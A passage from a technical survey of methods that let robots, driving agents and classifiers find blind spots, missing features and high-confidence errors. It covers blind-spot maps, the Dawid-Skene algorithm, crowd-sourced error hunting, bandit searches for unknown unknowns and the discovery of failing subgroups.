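A TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, also used the method in a task where it had to get past several doors. It first took the shortest path and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding door type as a feature, it chose a push door first but then tried another pull door. It could not yet tell whether the person objected to all pull doors or only to the one it had asked about. After another refusal, it took a longer path with only push doors.

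The journal version uses simulated driving and varies the passenger. A cautious passenger takes over in snow or on rainy nights, a conscientious one takes over when another car is waiting behind, and a rushed one takes over whenever the car hesitates. The car already tracked all of these conditions but did not use them in planning. In the town navigation task, it added only features that the simulated passenger used. In the obstacle-passing task, it needed fewer than 50 feedback signals to reach full or nearly full level-optimality in the states it visited.

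Without the search, the car often settled on handing over control completely because it could not predict when the passenger would intervene. This was right in some conditions but unnecessary in others. It also kept the car from getting the evidence it needed, since a passenger who is already driving has nothing to approve or override.

### When the search is certain to succeed

Basich and colleagues prove that, from some point on, no state is indiscriminate, provided that the person is consistent, the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and every feature the person uses is available to the robot. The second condition conflicts with the behaviour of the car that stopped asking.

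Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the answers will be predictable, not that the agent will find every missing feature. Suppose the driving agent from earlier has an ambulance behind it in 1% of the states that look the same to it. It asks permission to drive on, and the person answers at random 5% of the time, approving or refusing with equal probability. The person will approve between 96% and 97% of the time, so an agent that requires 95% confidence would never flag this state. A stricter threshold could catch the problem, but the agent would need many more answers to distinguish the ambulance's effect from the random answers.

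The proofs also don't address the difficulty of choosing the right candidate. In the 2020 argument, the features a person uses will eventually correlate with the feedback at least as strongly as any others. The red and blue doors are a counterexample if the robot ranks features one at a time, and a decoy that always matches the true feature would tie with it. The 2021 argument assumes that a useful set of features exists and that the robot will accept it. But a feature that matters in only a few states may improve overall accuracy by less than α. Basich and colleagues recognise this risk and set a low threshold for improvement in the 2021 version.

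Both versions of the guarantee depend most heavily on the assumption that the missing feature is already available to the robot and is missing only from its planner. If a person refuses to let the robot onto a pavement because of black ice that its sensors can't detect, the robot can notice the contradiction but has no feature that could resolve it. The campus features were also in a convenient form, such as "heavy" and "push". A real robot may have only camera images, in which no single pixel correlates much with the weight of a door.

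Contradictory feedback can also come from a feature the robot already uses but measures badly in a new environment. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that adds a feature whenever feedback doesn't fit its existing ones will keep enlarging its representation and may pick up spurious correlations. They propose checking whether an existing feature has failed to generalise before concluding that one is missing, and test this with physical corrections to a simulated robot arm.

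### People who change their minds or disagree

The method treats any contradiction beyond a small amount of noise as a sign of a missing feature, but people have other reasons to contradict themselves. Someone may refuse heavy doors at first and approve them after watching the robot open a few. The robot would then have an even split of refusals and approvals that no property of the doors explains. If someone refuses more often when tired, the robot might add the time of day as a feature and predict the person's answers better without learning anything about doors. A person may also be reacting to what they expect the robot to do next. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), Basich's dissertation, addresses this case with a separate extension.

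Basich and colleagues suggest training people before deployment, giving them standard criteria, and letting them signal when they are unsure. In the journal version's simulations of the basic planner, a person who was 80% consistent had to give roughly twice as much feedback as one who was 90% or 100% consistent before the car became level-optimal. A person who started at 60% and improved with each trip caused little delay. These simulations did not include a feature search, where early mistakes could do more lasting damage by leading the robot to adopt a wrong feature.

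Several people can give a robot contradictory feedback even if each of them is perfectly consistent. The journal version includes records of two safety drivers overriding a real self-driving prototype. The correlation between one of the car's features and a certain type of override was −0.06 for one driver and 0.30 for the other. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single model of feedback fits everyone. They also take the generally weak correlations as a sign that the car lacked features the drivers used. They state that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, but their table includes −0.410 and −0.549, both for the second driver. Weak correlations are poor evidence of missing features in any case, since features can matter in combination and drivers' overrides can be noisy.

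When people give contradictory feedback, the missing feature may be who is giving it. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) describe a robot that can call on either an expert, who can steer it across ice, or an apprentice, who can't. If the robot doesn't distinguish between them, it sees a success rate of about 50% on ice and always avoids ice, even when the expert is available. The paper's system adds each operator's identity and condition to the state, assuming the robot can observe both.

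This works well when people differ in skill. But people can also disagree about what the robot should be allowed to do, as chatbot raters often do about chatbots. Knowing who is answering then makes each answer predictable, but it does not settle whose judgment the robot should follow.

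## Mapping the states in which the agent is likely to be wrong

Searching through unused measurements fails when none of them captures the missing feature. The agent can still learn which of its state descriptions tend to accompany mistakes, and ask for help when one of them comes up. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier to identify where mistakes are likely for agents that learn in a simulator and then act in a world with features the simulator lacked. The classifier learns from a limited number of answers from an oracle, a person or better-equipped system that sees the real state.

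### One bad action proves a blind spot

Let π be the policy the agent learned in the simulator, so its action in a real state s is π(φ(s)). The function A(s, a) equals 1 if action a is unacceptable to the oracle in state s, and 0 otherwise. A description o is a blind spot if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s with φ(s) = o.

One unacceptable action proves that a description is a blind spot, but a description can still be unsafe after any number of acceptable ones. If 1% of the states that share a description contain an ambulance, the agent has a 37% chance of visiting 100 of those states without meeting an ambulance. The number of acceptable labels needed to call a description safe depends on how rare an error people are willing to miss.

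Under this definition, a description is a blind spot whether the agent's action is unacceptable in 1% of the states that share it or in all of them. If the action is unacceptable in all of them, the representation may be adequate and more training could fix the error. A blind spot alone is therefore not evidence of a missing feature. Contradictory answers, like those about push and pull doors, are stronger evidence.

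### Misleading labels

Labels can mislead the agent in two ways. State representation noise arises because the oracle judges a real state, but the agent can only record the label under its own description of that state. If the same description covers ordinary streets and streets with ambulances, the "acceptable" labels from ordinary streets make the blind spot look safe. Action mismatch noise arises when the oracle shows what it would do instead of judging what the agent would do. If the oracle changes lanes where the agent would have stayed in its lane, both actions may be fine, but the agent records a possible error, which makes a safe description look like a blind spot.

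Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare five types of feedback, all of which have state representation noise:

| Feedback | States that get labels | What the label records | Action mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | Random ones | Whether the oracle accepts the agent's action | No |
| Random, compared | Random ones | Whether the oracle would act differently | Yes |
| Demonstrations | Those the oracle visits | Whether the oracle acts differently | Yes |
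| Reviewed demonstrations | Those the oracle visits | Whether the oracle accepts the agent's action where the two differ | No |
| Corrections | Those the agent visits under supervision | Whether the oracle steps in | No |

People would not normally give feedback on randomly chosen states, so the random feedback types serve as a benchmark. Corrections take more human effort than demonstrations because they need constant supervision.

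### From labels to a map

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first combine the labels for each description using the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The algorithm estimates α, the share of descriptions that are blind spots, and a confusion matrix of the rates at which blind spots and safe descriptions receive each label. Blind spots receive the label "unacceptable" at rate u, and safe descriptions receive it at rate v.

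The algorithm starts by treating each description's share of unacceptable labels as its probability of being a blind spot. From these probabilities it calculates α, u and v. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability for each description with n unacceptable and m acceptable labels:

P(blind spot) = αuⁿ(1 − u)ᵐ / [αuⁿ(1 − u)ᵐ + (1 − α)vⁿ(1 − v)ᵐ].

It repeats these two calculations until the numbers settle.

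When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, a safe description never gets an unacceptable label, so v is fixed at 0. Suppose α = 0.2 and u = 0.3. Five acceptable labels then lower the probability of a blind spot from 20% to 4%, and one unacceptable label raises it to 100%. When the labels come from comparing actions, the algorithm must also estimate v. With the same α and u, and v = 0.1, one mismatch in five labels gives a probability of about 22%, and three give about 80%.

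Using the same u for every blind spot is risky when some errors are much rarer than others. A description that hides an ambulance 1% of the time has an 82% chance of getting 20 acceptable labels in a row. After those 20 labels, with α = 0.2, u = 0.3 and v = 0, the algorithm would estimate the probability of a blind spot at only 0.02%.

In the second step, the researchers train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict blind spots among descriptions the agent has not visited. They give more weight to examples whose labels are more certain. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everything safe, so the researchers oversample the blind spots, repeating them in the training data until the two classes are equally common.

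Oversampling makes the forest overestimate how common blind spots are. To correct for this, the researchers hold back 30% of the data and choose a threshold at which the share of held-back data the forest flags matches the estimated share of blind spots in the training data. The agent asks for help whenever the forest's output exceeds this threshold.

### Results in two games

In Catcher, a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. The agent trained with only good fruit. In the version that stands in for the real world, bad fruit sometimes falls in the right half of the screen, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under it. The agent sees where the fruit is but not which kind. In FlappyBird, a bird has to fly between pipes, and the agent learned to fly high and swoop down to the gaps. It loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes,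 but it can't see what a pipe is made of.

The oracles were programs. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only actions that were much worse than the best. The researchers scored the maps by F1, which is high only if most flagged descriptions are blind spots and most blind spots are flagged. A perfect score is 1. These are the scores in Catcher on descriptions with no labels:

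| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random, compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |

The algorithm performed well with noisy labels from random states but much worse with the kinds of feedback people could realistically give, so the choice of states mattered more than the accuracy of each label. Reviewing the demonstrations even lowered the score with a lenient oracle. The review removed false alarms but left too few "unacceptable" labels for the algorithm to estimate the share of blind spots well.

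In FlappyBird, the researchers measured the reward when the agent used its map to decide when to ask the oracle for the best action:

| Help | Reward, strict oracle | Time asking | Reward, lenient oracle | Time asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Map from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
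| Map from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With a lenient oracle and a map from corrections, the agent asked for help 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap between no help and constant help. It still made many serious mistakes. The classifier gave equal weight to missed blind spots and needless questions, so a lower threshold would suit tasks where mistakes are more serious. The researchers did not test an agent that asked equally often but at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking in the right places.

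### Why demonstrations steer around the informative states

An expert at Catcher moves away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain no states close to it. The agent mistakes all fruit for good fruit, so it heads into those states. Corrections follow the agent's own path until the oracle steps in, so they provide labels closer to the states where the agent will go wrong. In FlappyBird, an expert flies low near a copper pipe, while a correction lets the bird climb a little first.

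This also explains how reviewed demonstrations could be worse than no help at all. While the expert is still far from the danger, a lenient oracle accepts the agent's different action, so the map marks those states as safe. The agent continues without asking for help and reaches states the map has no data on. Without the review, the map marks the early disagreements as blind spots. The agent then asks for help early enough for the oracle to steer it away from the danger, so an inaccurate map can still produce a good reward.

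A more accurate Dawid-Skene step can also come with a lower reward. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) replaced the expert in Catcher with an oracle that chose randomly among acceptable actions. Its more varied behaviour raised the step's accuracy from 48% to 93%, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had underestimated the share of blind spots, so it set the threshold too high and the agent asked for help only 15% of the time instead of 29%. The agent did much better when a third of its labels came from expert demonstrations, which were used to estimate that share, and the rest came from varied ones.

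The researchers also tested an agent that had not finished learning in the simulator. It disagreed with the expert more often, so it asked for help 51% of the time and earned a reward of 53.9. They report that performance was better with both an imperfect oracle and an imperfect agent than with either alone. In their table, this is not true of reward, which was 17.7 with both and 53.9 with the imperfect agent alone, although the agent asked for help only 9% of the time with both.

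Corrections also leave a gap, because the oracle stops the agent before it reaches the most dangerous states. An agent that starts a game close to bad fruit then has no data about the danger. In the 2020 version, the agent estimates how its actions change its description of the world and copies each "unacceptable" label to the descriptions it would probably have reached next. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent make mistakes and labelling them, which would be too dangerous outside a game. But copying labels can mark some safe descriptions as blind spots. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations improved the reward in both games.

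Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have a robot choose both which states to ask about and which type of feedback to request. The robot groups similar states, asks more often about groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions, and weighs the cost of each feedback type against the chance of getting an answer. They tested this in simulation and assumed that people answer immediately and accurately.

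Real people correct a robot late, so it may attribute the correction to the wrong action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they have not tackled this problem or large state spaces. With camera images, the agent would rarely get the same description twice, so it would have few labels to combine for each description unless it first grouped similar images.

### When blind spots do not correlate with anything the agent sees

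A map can indicate where ambulances are likely without detecting them if the agent observes something correlated with them, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that such a correlation exists, and one does in their games. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only in the right half of the screen, and the agent observes the fruit's position.

The ambulance example shows how much this matters. As before, 1% of the situations that look alike contain an ambulance, and driving on then carries a penalty of 100. Now suppose the agent can also notice large white vehicles. One is behind it in 5% of these situations, including 90% of those with an ambulance. Each question carries a penalty of 2 and always leads to the right action.

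| When the agent asks | Time asking | Ambulances missed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| When a large white vehicle is behind it | 5% | 10% | 0.20 |
| At random | 5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

Without the correlation, the agent can't choose when to ask any better than at random. Each question prevents an average loss of 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent would do better never to ask. If an ambulance could be behind the car on any street, every street would be a blind spot by definition, and a correct map would be useless because it would mark them all.

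The same example shows a limit of the map, which gives the probability that a description hides at least one error rather than the probability that the agent is about to make one. The agent's action can be right 99% of the time in a description that is certainly a blind spot. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent also needs to know how often it is wrong there and how much harm the error would do. The 2020 version leaves this calculation to future work.

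Engineers can instead draw a map using conditions the agent doesn't see. *ROBOGATE* (2026) maps a robot's failures at picking up and placing objects over eight conditions, including friction, mass and an off-centre weight. Such a map can separate situations that look alike to the robot, but the robot can use it during a task only if something measures those conditions. Designers also have to choose the right conditions beforehand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that robots controlled by neural networks still fail in ways designers may be unable to anticipate, sometimes after seemingly indistinguishable changes in their surroundings.

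Other recent work tries to detect failures as they develop. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) scores what the robot observes and what it plans to do, to separate likely failures from situations that are merely unfamiliar. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors the internal activity of the robot's control network. If the robot's input lacks a feature, such monitors can detect the resulting mistake only once it has visible consequences.

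These maps and monitors don't supply the missing feature, but the agent can sometimes get it by looking. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to pick up a block outside its field of view with the nearer hand. An operator who knows where the block is picks the nearer hand, but a robot that learns from the recording can only guess, and it chooses correctly half the time. The solution is for the operator to turn and look for the block first, so that the recording shows where it is.

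### When the helper has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the earlier assumption that the oracle knows the right answer. In its driving simulation, the agent drives well around trucks but has never encountered an ambulance, while the human handles ambulances but not trucks. The agent can sense ambulances in this version, but it ignores them because they played no part in its training.

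To find the features it should have used, the agent learns to predict the human's actions from demonstrations and keeps any feature that improves the predictions. If the agent and the human disagree when one of these features is present, the agent records a possible blind spot of its own; otherwise, it attributes the disagreement to human error. It also predicts what the human would do in the simulator and records a human blind spot wherever that action would score badly. One random forest then estimates the probability that the agent has a blind spot in the current state, and another does the same for the human. The human takes over if the agent's probability is higher.

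In the driving task and a new version of Catcher, this did almost as well as a hand-off rule trained on real-world rewards. Selecting features was essential because trees were green in the simulator and red outside it, so an agent that kept all its features treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control. The method does not cover states in which both the agent and the human have a blind spot. It also needs features that correlate with the agent's errors. If the best available feature detected only 30% of ambulances, the agent could learn to hand over control only in those cases.

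When two parties miss different features, the best partner may not be the one that performs best alone. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person and a machine each see two of four relevant features, so each can tell only four categories of situation apart. The person decides whether to act or hand over to the machine, and the loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one.

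The average loss is 204 if the person acts alone and 54.5 if she can hand over to a machine designed to perform as well as possible on its own. It falls to 5.3 if the designer ignores the one category that the person handles perfectly. A handover to this machine implies that the situation is not in that category, which can't be inferred from the machine's own features. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. They also assume that the person knows which categories the machine handles better than she does.

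A robot can also learn when a person's help is likely to be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy for asking on 134 simulated missions. In the same training, the policy learned to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its photographs of objects.

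| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests for help | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants did not trust the robot significantly more with the learned policy or find its requests more useful. The task was also easier than finding blind spots in one important respect, because a stuck robot can measure its own lack of progress, while a car blocking an ambulance does not detect its mistake.

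No method for deciding when to ask an expert for help works best everywhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, where agents had to learn when to hand over control without access to the expert or the test tasks during training. All the methods fell well short of a policy trained with access to both. To choose among policies without that access, the paper used an undertrained copy of the agent as a stand-in for the novice and the fully trained agent as a stand-in for the expert. This worked well, but both stand-ins receive the same input, so the setup can't reproduce errors that arise because the expert sees something the agent doesn't.

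## Searching for errors a classifier makes with high confidence

A classifier assigns each input to a category, and most classifiers also output a confidence between 0 and 1. Uncertainty sampling asks a human oracle about the inputs with the lowest confidence, which are called known unknowns. It misses unknown unknowns, the inputs the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because it selects high-confidence inputs last.

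Recent language models make such errors too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) located the first mistake in each task that Qwen and Llama agents attempted. Both models stated a confidence above 0.84 at that step. In about six in ten of these tasks the agent later undid the damage, but it had used so many steps that fewer than one in ten succeeded. Checking only low-confidence steps would therefore have missed many of the mistakes that mattered.

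### Paying people to beat the machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studies classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, and an advertising firm usually doesn't find out when its classifier misses one. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hate speech pages and 95% of harmless pages, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that it missed, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

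The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages the classifier got wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted reviewers confirmed. At first they had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the output was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, so that they could reject pages the classifier had clearly flagged when workers were supposed to find hate speech it had missed. Finally, they made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

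The adult-content classifier was wrong on 25% of the pages workers submitted, and the hate-speech classifier was wrong on 27%. When other people checked pages sampled evenly across levels of confidence, they found error rates of 16% and 9%. This comparison favours the workers because it leaves out pages they looked at and decided not to submit. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence.

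The errors the workers found followed patterns, since a new model could learn to tell the pages the classifier had missed from those it had wrongly flagged. But a model trained on these errors did poorly on the errors from the sampled pages, and vice versa, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of error.

### Partitioning the inputs and exploring the parts

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of inputs, so people only had to label them. Their method uses only the classifier's output and confidence for each input, so it works even if the model's training data and inner workings are secret. The user names a critical class for which false positives are harmful. The method then searches the inputs that the model assigned to this class with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in their experiments). It assumes that errors caused by biased training data occur in clusters,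 as they would among white dogs if the training data contained none.

In the first phase, the method divides the inputs into parts, each described by a short rule such as "white and no whiskers". A standard algorithm proposes candidate rules by looking for frequent combinations of feature values. Each rule q gets a weight

g(q) = λ₁F_in − λ₂F_out + λ₃C_in − λ₄C_out + λ₅L.

F_in measures how much the features of the inputs that fit the rule differ from their average, and F_out measures how far those inputs are from inputs that fit other rules. C_in and C_out do the same for confidence, and L is the length of the rule. A low weight means the rule is short and describes a compact, distinct group. The method repeatedly picks the rule with the highest ratio of newly covered inputs to weight until it has covered every input. Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, but the total weight from this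 method is always within a factor of ln N of the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs.

In the second phase, a bandit algorithm decides which part to take the next input from. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Here the payoff is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 for anything else, minus 0.2 times the cost of the label. After trying each part once, the algorithm picks the part i with the highest value of

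ūᵢ + √(2 log n / nᵢ),

where ūᵢ is the part's average payoff, nᵢ is the number of labels from it, and n is the total number of labels. Suppose one part has an average payoff of 0.5 after ten labels and the only other part has 0.3 after two. Their scores are about 1.20 and 1.88, so the algorithm tries the less explored part even though its average is lower.

An ordinary bandit algorithm is designed for payoffs that stay the same, but each error found leaves one fewer to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give less weight to old payoffs from a part as its inputs run out. A payoff observed when 20 inputs remained counts half as much once only 10 remain, both in the average and in nᵢ.

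They tested the method on four datasets:

| Data | Critical class | Bias introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 snippets of film reviews | Positive | Some groups of negative snippets missing from training |
| 10,000 subjective and objective snippets | Objective | Groups of snippets missing in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Cat | Training only on black dogs and on cats that are not black |

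The budget was enough to label 20% of the inputs in the search. The first phase concentrated the errors in fewer parts. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread, was 32–37% lower than with random parts of the same sizes. For comparison, going from eight equally affected parts to four would lower entropy by 33%.

The bandit algorithm lost less potential payoff than the other algorithms on three datasets, but an existing algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The whole method also did better than choosing inputs at random, by low confidence, or by distance from the training data. The paper shows these gains only as curves, without numbers. On the photos, the search concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and selected fewer white cats, which the training data included.

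### Counting errors or covering them

This payoff counts the fiftieth misclassified white chihuahua the same as the first misclassified brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that it rewards finding the same weakness repeatedly. In their test with cats and dogs, most of the first five errors found by an ideal bandit strategy were similar tabby cats near a cage. Counting errors also gives no credit for showing how far a weakness extends, and it weights errors on rare and common inputs equally.

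Bansal and Weld instead score a set of errors by how well it covers the inputs the classifier is likely to receive:

U = Σₓ c(x) × max sim(x, s).

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence on input x, and the maximum is over all errors s found so far. The similarity sim(x, s) = exp(−d(x, s)/σ) falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance d between the inputs grows, and σ sets how quickly. For example, suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 photos of tabbies and 50 photos of black cats. An error has a similarity of about 0.8 to photos of its own kind and about 0 to the others. The first tabby error then adds about 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 points, a second tabby adds almost nothing, and a first black cat adds about 36.

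Their search estimates the probability that each input is misclassified, multiplies it by the expected gain in coverage, and asks about the input with the highest product. On their versions of the same four datasets, it scored 24–46% higher on coverage than the bandit method, which does not try to maximise coverage. Even asking about the least confident inputs beat the bandit method on this measure. On average, their search reached 60.9% of the coverage score of a similar search that was given the location of every error in advance.

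Coverage is a better goal for someone who wants to understand a classifier's weaknesses, but rare errors add little to it, however harmful they are. To find an error like blocking an ambulance, a designer would also have to weight each input by the harm a mistake on it would cause.

### When a confident error reveals a missing feature

A confident error need not mean that a feature is missing. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that every error falls into at least one of four categories:

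| Type of error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A training example has the wrong label | Correct the label |
| Learner | Some available model fits the examples, but training picks one that doesn't | Change the training method |
| Boundary | Adding this input to the training data with the right label fixes the error | Add examples |
| Representation | No available model fits the correctly labelled examples | Add a feature or allow more flexible models |

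Misclassifying the white dog is a boundary error, because a classifier trained on enough white dogs can use nose shape instead of colour. Many errors from *Beat the Machine* may be of the same kind, since a model could learn their patterns.

To find the cause of an error, an engineer can add the misclassified input to the training data with its correct label and retrain. Meek recommends using a consistent learner, which fits the training examples if any available model can, because this rules out learner errors. If the new model fits every example, the error was a boundary error. Otherwise, either a label is wrong or the representation is inadequate, and no program can determine which from the data alone.

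Meek proposes showing a person an invalidation set, a smallest possible group of training examples that the learner can't fit. This set has at most k + 2 examples for a linear classifier with k features, and at most two for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If the labels are right, no model of that type can classify all of these examples correctly with the existing features.

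As an example, suppose a car has to judge whether it is safe to drive on, using only its speed, the gap ahead and whether its lane is clear:

| Recording | Speed | Gap ahead | Lane clear | Safe to drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | 20 m | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 km/h | 20 m | Yes | No |

A classifier could fit either recording alone, but any classifier with these features, however flexible, must get one of them wrong. The recordings form a contrast pair, which means that the agent represents them alike but people judge them differently. Someone who watches both can confirm the labels and point out the ambulance behind the car in B. Once a person has checked the labels, the pair proves that a feature is missing.

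A larger invalidation set is weaker evidence that a feature is missing. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. No linear classifier can fit all four combinations, but no two have the same feature values, so a more flexible model would fit them all without a new feature.

Detailed measurements can cause the retraining test to overlook a missing feature. If the gap were 20.0 metres in A and 20.1 in B, a nearest-neighbour classifier could memorise both, and the test would wrongly indicate a boundary error even though the classifier would still fail on new recordings. For detailed inputs, a better sign of a missing feature is that errors on new examples continue however much similar data the model receives.

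### How partitioning can hide the missing distinction

The rules in the first phase of Lakkaraju and colleagues' method depend only on features and confidence, so recordings A and B would always be in the same part. Suppose that part contains 1,000 identical-looking streets, 10 of them with an ambulance. Finding one of the ten by chance would not show where the others were. The bandit algorithm would also tend to switch from this part to others with more errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their method needs features that can characterise the errors, and that without such features no method could beat a blind search.

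Coverage can also hide the distinction if it measures distance with the same three features. Finding one ambulance would then fully cover all 1,000 streets, although the classifier is right about 990 of them, and further searching there would add nothing to the score. Bansal and Weld measure distance with words or raw pixels instead of the classifier's representation, which helps if the missing distinction affects those distances.

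Better-calibrated confidence would not solve the problem either. A perfectly calibrated classifier would still be 99% confident on these streets and wrong 1% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 0.65, a missing feature produces unknown unknowns if it changes the answer in less than 35% of the inputs that look alike to the classifier. If it changes the answer more often, up to half the time, the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold and the errors become known unknowns.

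Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) deal with this more visible case in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*. In their example, clinics without CT scanners record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. Their method assumes that confident predictions are right and obtains extra features for patients whose predictions have low confidence. They consider searching for confident errors intractable when features are insufficient, unless an oracle can still give exact labels. An oracle who sees the missing feature can give them, but the search still has no guide to where the errors are.

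People can sometimes provide that guide, because they can think of exceptions that the data do not describe. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) use a bandit algorithm to choose among a model's decision rules, then ask crowd workers for examples that fit the chosen rule but that the model gets wrong. Someone shown the rule "drive on if the lane is clear" might think of an ambulance even if no sensor in the car could detect one.

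### Finding failing subgroups automatically

Engineers testing an image classifier often already have correct labels and want to know what the errors have in common. Automatic methods look for failing subgroups, which are sets of images that share a feature a person could name and on which the classifier does much worse. Most of these methods group images by the internal output of a neural network.

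Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four such methods on classifiers with known failing subgroups. They trained 100 classifiers to detect squares in synthetic images, mislabelling one to three kinds of training image for each so that it failed on those kinds. They then repeated the test with photographs from the COCO dataset. They measured each method's discovery rate, the share of the known failing subgroups it found, and its false discovery rate, the share of its suggestions that matched none of them.

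| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The results were much worse on photographs, even though a looser match counted as a discovery. All the methods did worse when a classifier had several failing subgroups, partly because they merged different subgroups. Most also did worse when the subgroups were narrowly defined. The error rate within a suggested group can also be misleading. If a classifier recognises 90% of zebras pictured with people, a method that returns only the 10% it misses makes it look as if the classifier always fails on zebras pictured with people.

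These tests do not show whether the methods can reveal a missing feature. A classifier can fail on exactly the planted subgroups only if it distinguishes them from other images, and Plumb and colleagues excluded classifiers that had not learned to do so. They also warn that planted failures may differ from natural ones.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report better results with networks that first predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then use only those concepts to choose a label. Their method changes one predicted concept at a time to find which ones influence the errors. It then groups the misclassified images by these concepts and names the ones that define each group. For each known failing subgroup, the researchers checked the ten most typical images in the group that best matched it. Across four datasets, 83–100% of these images belonged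 to the subgroup when the two stages of the network were trained together, compared with 41–86% for Domino.

The method also distinguishes two causes of failure. In some groups, the network predicts a concept incorrectly, for example by classifying a handwritten 3 as a 2. In others, it predicts every concept correctly, but the combination was rare in its training data. In a dataset of celebrity faces, about 1.5% of the men had blond hair and no big nose, compared with 22% of the women, and the network often misclassified those men. More examples could fix such errors. If a network kept failing on a common combination of correctly predicted concepts, a missing concept would be a likely cause. But the method requires complete concept annotations, so it could not identify the missing concept.

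Such methods also suit some failures better than others. Zhang (2025) points out in *GH-ESD* that most of them divide images by preset attributes or by regions of a network's representation. Common benchmarks also leave out failures that depend on how objects in an image relate to each other.

### Searching language and vision-language models

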